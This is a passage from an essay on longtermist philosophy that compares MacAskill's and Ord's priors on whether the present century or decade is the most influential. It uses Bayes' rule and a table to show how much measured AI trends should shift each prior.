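In the same 2020 paper, MacAskill argues that people alive today are very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. He starts with a prior, the probability someone should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior for being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity spreads to other stars and a trillion trillion people follow, the prior is one in a million trillion.

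Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet people rightly believe the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill thinks the conclusion that we live at the most important time ever deserves the same suspicion, because poor reasoning could easily lead people to it. Current events are vivid, and people who want more action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it.

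He also argues from history. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and didn't know about most of the dangers that worry people now. That person would have done better to leave money to the present than to try to improve the distant future directly. People today probably have equally serious gaps in their knowledge, so perhaps they should leave money to their descendants, which at a 5% return would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years.

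That advice fails if the chance to influence the future disappears before anyone can spend the money, which is what people who worry about lock-in fear. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds important ambiguities in his definition of an influential time.

In 2019, MacAskill published an early version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which spread the probability evenly over the centuries that civilisation might last. This gave 1 in a million for the present century, or 1 in 100,000 if he counted only the first tenth of that time. Toby Ord objected to this prior at the time, pointing out that extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once. If each century carries some risk of such an event, it is more likely to come early than late.

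Ord's starting point was Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. A seminar notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, or FHI, where Ord presented the rule, explains that the estimate falls as time passes without the event. After *n* centuries without it, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1 / (n + 2).

Modern humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which gives roughly half that. But he thought counting people made more sense than counting centuries, since there are more chances for something decisive to happen in a century with more people. He estimated that about one in 20 of all people who have ever lived are alive today, which raises the Jeffreys figure to around 1 in 40.

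MacAskill answers that the reasons for expecting early people to be influential are evidence and don't belong in the prior. He also objects that Ord's result depends heavily on what one counts, and it does change a hundredfold when one counts people instead of centuries. Laplace's rule also implies that the event should almost certainly have happened already, since it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without it. Ord accepted that this counted against the rule, though he didn't think it was fatal.

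Ord seems right that an even spread is a poor model for an event that can happen only once, but his argument doesn't give a particular number. He and MacAskill are also estimating slightly different things, since Ord's rule gives the chance that a decisive event happens soon and MacAskill asks when people can do the most good.

### The same trends with two priors

MacAskill complained in 2020 that the arguments for living at a uniquely important time were informal and generally not based on extrapolating trends. METR's chart and the benchmarks now supply trends for the first premise. Bayes' rule shows how much difference they should make:

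posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose someone in 2020 gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within the decade, close to Cotra's estimate at the time. Suppose also, very generously, that today's trends were certain to appear if such AI was on its way and impossible otherwise. A decisive decade requires the AI to arrive, so the probability of seeing these trends is 1 if the decade is decisive and about 0.1 if it isn't, since the AI could arrive without being decisive. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10.

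The table applies that ratio to MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 and Ord's 1 in 40. Dividing each by ten gives a rough prior for a single decade.

| | MacAskill's prior | Ord's prior, counting people |
|---|---|---|
| This century is decisive | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40 |
| This decade is decisive | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Prior odds for the decade | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 399 |
| Odds after seeing the trends | 10 to 999,999 | 10 to 399 |
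| Probability after seeing the trends | 0.001% | 2.4% |

The trends make the claim about ten times as likely in both columns, but the two results still differ by a factor of about 2,400. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the prior. Even a likelihood ratio of 100, which MacAskill describes as "decisive" by the usual standard, would give probabilities of 0.01% and 20%.

Better measurements of AI could not close this gap, because the example already treats the arrival of transformative AI as certain. The remaining uncertainty is whether the other three premises are true once it arrives. The first prior implies a chance of 1 in 100,000 that they are, and the second about 1 in 40. Someone who finds the lock-in mechanisms convincing might put the chance at 1 in 2. For that person, the same trends would raise the probability of a decisive decade from 5% to 50%.

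MacAskill replied in 2020 that informal arguments about the distant future are not nearly strong enough to justify such a figure. He had still raised his own estimate above his prior. In 2019 he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, partly because economic growth is so unusually fast, but said the numbers felt made up and unstable.

The decisive-decade claim is also easier to defend than the claim MacAskill attacks, because it compares this decade with a typical one rather than with all of time. MacAskill considers a narrower comparison with the next 1,000 years, since people may not be able to pass resources on for much longer than that. Spreading the probability evenly over those 100 decades gives this one a prior of 1 in 100, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to about 9%.

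He still thought this narrower claim unlikely. He accepted that the present is special in some ways, such as its rapid growth and humanity's confinement to a single planet, but thought the same would probably be true of the next few centuries. These features therefore gave him no reason to think this decade more influential than one in the 22nd century. Measured trends in AI do give such a reason, if the arrival of AI is what makes a decade influential.
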